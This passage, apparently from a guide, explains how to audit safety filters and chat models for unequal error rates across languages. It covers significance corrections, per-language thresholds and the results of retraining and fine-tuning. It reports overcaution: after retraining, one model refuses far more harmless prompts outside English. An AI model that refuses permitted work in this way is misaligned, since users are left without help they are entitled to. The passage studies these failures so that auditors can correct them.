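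Their version doesn't match texts on severity. An auditor with severity ratings can match them by shuffling labels only among texts of the same severity. With translated pairs, the auditor can swap the two labels within each pair.

Texts made from the same template have to be shuffled as a group. A filter often treats them alike, so shuffling them separately would underestimate the gap expected by chance.

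The test by Sabadin and colleagues had about 140 sentences of implicit hate per language, made from only about 20 templates. This made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent sentences. Since chance gaps shrink with the square root of the sample size, the 140 sentences gave about as much precision as 50 independent ones. An auditor who can add more texts should therefore commission new templates before filling the old ones with more words.

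An audit can also measure how much the error rates vary across all the languages, which depends less on the two extremes. Sampling noise inflates this figure too. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, propose an estimator of the variance between groups that removes the inflation. In one real dataset, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups that were no longer significant after the correction.

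### What if there are thousands of tests?

A single-filter audit that compares nine languages with English has nine main comparisons for each error rate. A many-filter design that tests each prompt separately would need 2,700 tests for 300 prompts in nine languages. At the 5% level, about 135 of those tests would produce false flags if no DIF existed.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that test and all those before it.

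Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.031 and 0.045, and four above 0.2. Six are below 0.05. The limit is 0.005 for the smallest p-value and rises by 0.005 for each one after it. The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit (0.019 against 0.020), so the auditor flags the first four tests.

Dhar and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in their study of translated exam questions. Zhou and colleagues used Holm's method, which is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false flag. In the example, Holm's method would flag only the first two tests. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for suspicious prompts, since native speakers will review the flagged prompts anyway. Holm's method is better for drawing a few public conclusions about whole languages.

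Either correction makes real DIF harder to detect. Among 2,700 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.00002 to be significant on its own. An audit with only a dozen or so filters may therefore flag nothing even when some prompts have substantial DIF.

Very large samples can make differences statistically significant even when they are too small to matter. With 20,000 harmless texts per language, false positive rates of 10.0% and 10.7% would differ significantly, though few operators would act on such a gap. An auditor should therefore require a minimum difference as well as statistical significance. That minimum should depend on the false positive rate, because a 2-point difference matters more if the English rate is 1% than if it is 30%.

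### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the auditor finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The translation changed the request, or native speakers reject the label | Correct the item and run it again, or drop it in every language |
| A judge model misread the replies | Have native speakers relabel them |
| The filter is stricter by a similar amount at every severity level | Set a separate threshold for that language |
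| The filter is worse at telling harmful from harmless texts | Retrain it, and send uncertain cases to human reviewers in the meantime |
| The policy bans too much | Change the policy |

Exam boards may drop a question with DIF, but an auditor who dropped every text with DIF would discard the evidence of overblocking. The auditor should drop only faulty texts, and should drop them in every language so that the comparison stays fair.

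Zhang and colleagues suggest using prompts with large language-specific gaps to find translations that need repair or for further training, though they leave the training for future work. If a developer trains on these prompts, the auditor will need new ones, because good results on the old ones could reflect memorisation.

### What a new threshold costs

Suppose a classifier blocks texts that score 0.5 or more. In English, it blocks 10% of harmless texts and lets through 15% of harmful ones. The auditor also has its scores for 200 harmless and 200 harmful Spanish texts, and tries three thresholds:

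| Spanish threshold | Harmless texts blocked | Harmful texts let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 of 200 (22%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| 0.6 | 30 of 200 (15%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |
| 0.7 | 20 of 200 (10%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

A threshold of 0.7 brings the Spanish false positive rate down to the English level but raises the miss rate from 8% to 22%. None of the three thresholds matches English on both error rates. Changing the threshold can't fix this because the filter separates harmful from harmless texts less well in Spanish.

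To judge whether the change is worthwhile, the operator needs to know how common harmful messages are. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 Spanish messages are harmful, and the test rates apply to all 100,000. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would unblock 11,880 harmless messages and let through 140 more harmful ones. Many operators would accept that for mild insults but not for credible threats. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice because contrast items are harder to classify than everyday messages.

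The operator could instead send Spanish messages that score between 0.5 and 0.7 to human reviewers. If the reviewers always decided correctly, the false positive rate would be 10% and the miss rate 8%. But they would have to read about 12,000 of the 100,000 messages, nearly all of them harmless. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) points out that people whose language needs more human review may have to wait longer for a decision. Sabadin and colleagues recommend reviewers who speak the language, but such reviewers can be hard to find for smaller languages.

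Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, measured this trade-off for classifiers that sort African news by topic and tweets by sentiment. With one threshold for all languages, the news system passed 9.5% of Somali articles to a person, and 79.5% of the labels it assigned to the rest were correct. A separate Somali threshold raised that accuracy to 94.4% but increased the share of articles passed to a person to 42.9%.

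Setting each threshold took only 100 to 200 labelled texts per language, but those texts had to resemble the ones the system would later process. The tweet collection comes divided into a development part and a test part. When the researchers set the thresholds on the development part and evaluated them on the test part, the system fell well short of its reliability target in Moroccan Arabic. It met the target when they pooled the two parts and divided them at random.

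An operator can also set the threshold to keep the false positive rate within a chosen limit. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) does this for tools that detect hidden marks in AI-generated text, using the scores of unmarked text in each language to set that language's threshold. For a safety filter, the operator would use the scores of harmless texts. With 200 of these and a 5% target, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so one or two wrong labels can shift it noticeably. The operator should then measure both error rates on texts that weren't used to set the threshold.

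### What happened when researchers retrained models

A chat model's refusals usually have no threshold to adjust, so a developer may have to retrain the model. Neuwinger and colleagues retrained several small open models in two stages. The models first learned from examples of refusals to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones, mixed with general instructions. They then learned to prefer good replies over bad ones, mostly from pairs of replies they had generated themselves.

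The safety training covered 44 languages, including English, and the test covered those plus 16 new ones. The table compares three models before and after both stages. The figures for trained and new languages are averages that exclude English.

| | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered, trained languages | 10.2% → 1.1% | 16.0% → 2.0% | 24.3% → 2.8% |
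| Harmful prompts answered, new languages | 11.0% → 2.3% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused, English | 20.8% → 6.2% | 6.4% → 5.8% | 10.3% → 10.1% |
| Harmless prompts refused, trained languages | 11.4% → 6.5% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 2.6% → 22.1% |
| Harmless prompts refused, new languages | 6.9% → 5.7% | 4.0% → 6.8% | 2.3% → 14.1% |

All three models became much safer, even in languages that the safety training had not covered. The effect on harmless prompts varied a lot. Apertus improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Llama's refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed in English or the other languages covered by the training, but rose somewhat in those it had not covered.

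Retraining sharply increased Olmo's refusals of harmless prompts in most languages but left them level in English. Before retraining, Olmo refused more harmless prompts in Chinese and Russian than in English, but fewer in the other 57 languages. Afterwards, it refused more in 50 of the 59 than in English. A developer who retested only in English would have missed this overblocking.

Averaged over all 60 languages, Llama's refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 14.1% in the first stage and fell to 5.3% in the second, while the share of harmful prompts it answered stayed near 2%. Many of the extra refusals after the first stage were partial or hedged, so the size of the increase depends on how an auditor counts them.

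There were also drawbacks. Llama's score on a maths test fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and its refusals on a separate over-refusal test rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of those refusals may be correct, since the researchers' judge model classified about a fifth of that test's prompts as harmful. The rates in the table may also be too high, because native speakers disputed many of the "harmless" labels. Results for individual languages may also be unreliable, since a few had fewer than 30 usable replies.

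### Ordinary fine-tuning can undo an audit

Developers can also change a model's refusals without meaning to. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on 1,000 instructions and answers unrelated to safety. They used the same material in English and eight other languages, then tested the models with 440 harmful requests.

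The effects depended on the model, the training language and the test language. Training Llama 3.2 1B in Hindi raised its compliance with harmful requests from 34.5% to 50.5% in English but lowered it from 23.0% to 13.7% in Hindi. With a gentler training setting, its compliance in Hindi rose slightly instead, to 25.3%. Training Gemma 3 4B in Portuguese quadrupled its compliance with harmful requests in Portuguese.

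Hawkins and colleagues also gave the models ordinary harmless prompts in English. In most models, compliance with these prompts was not clearly related to compliance with harmful requests. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, complied less with both, probably because the training had damaged its general abilities.

Everyday prompts are too easy for the filter to wrongly block many of them, so the study doesn't show whether such training makes false positives more unequal across languages. But a company that fine-tunes a chat model for customer service in Hindi can't assume that an audit of the original model still applies, in Hindi or in English.
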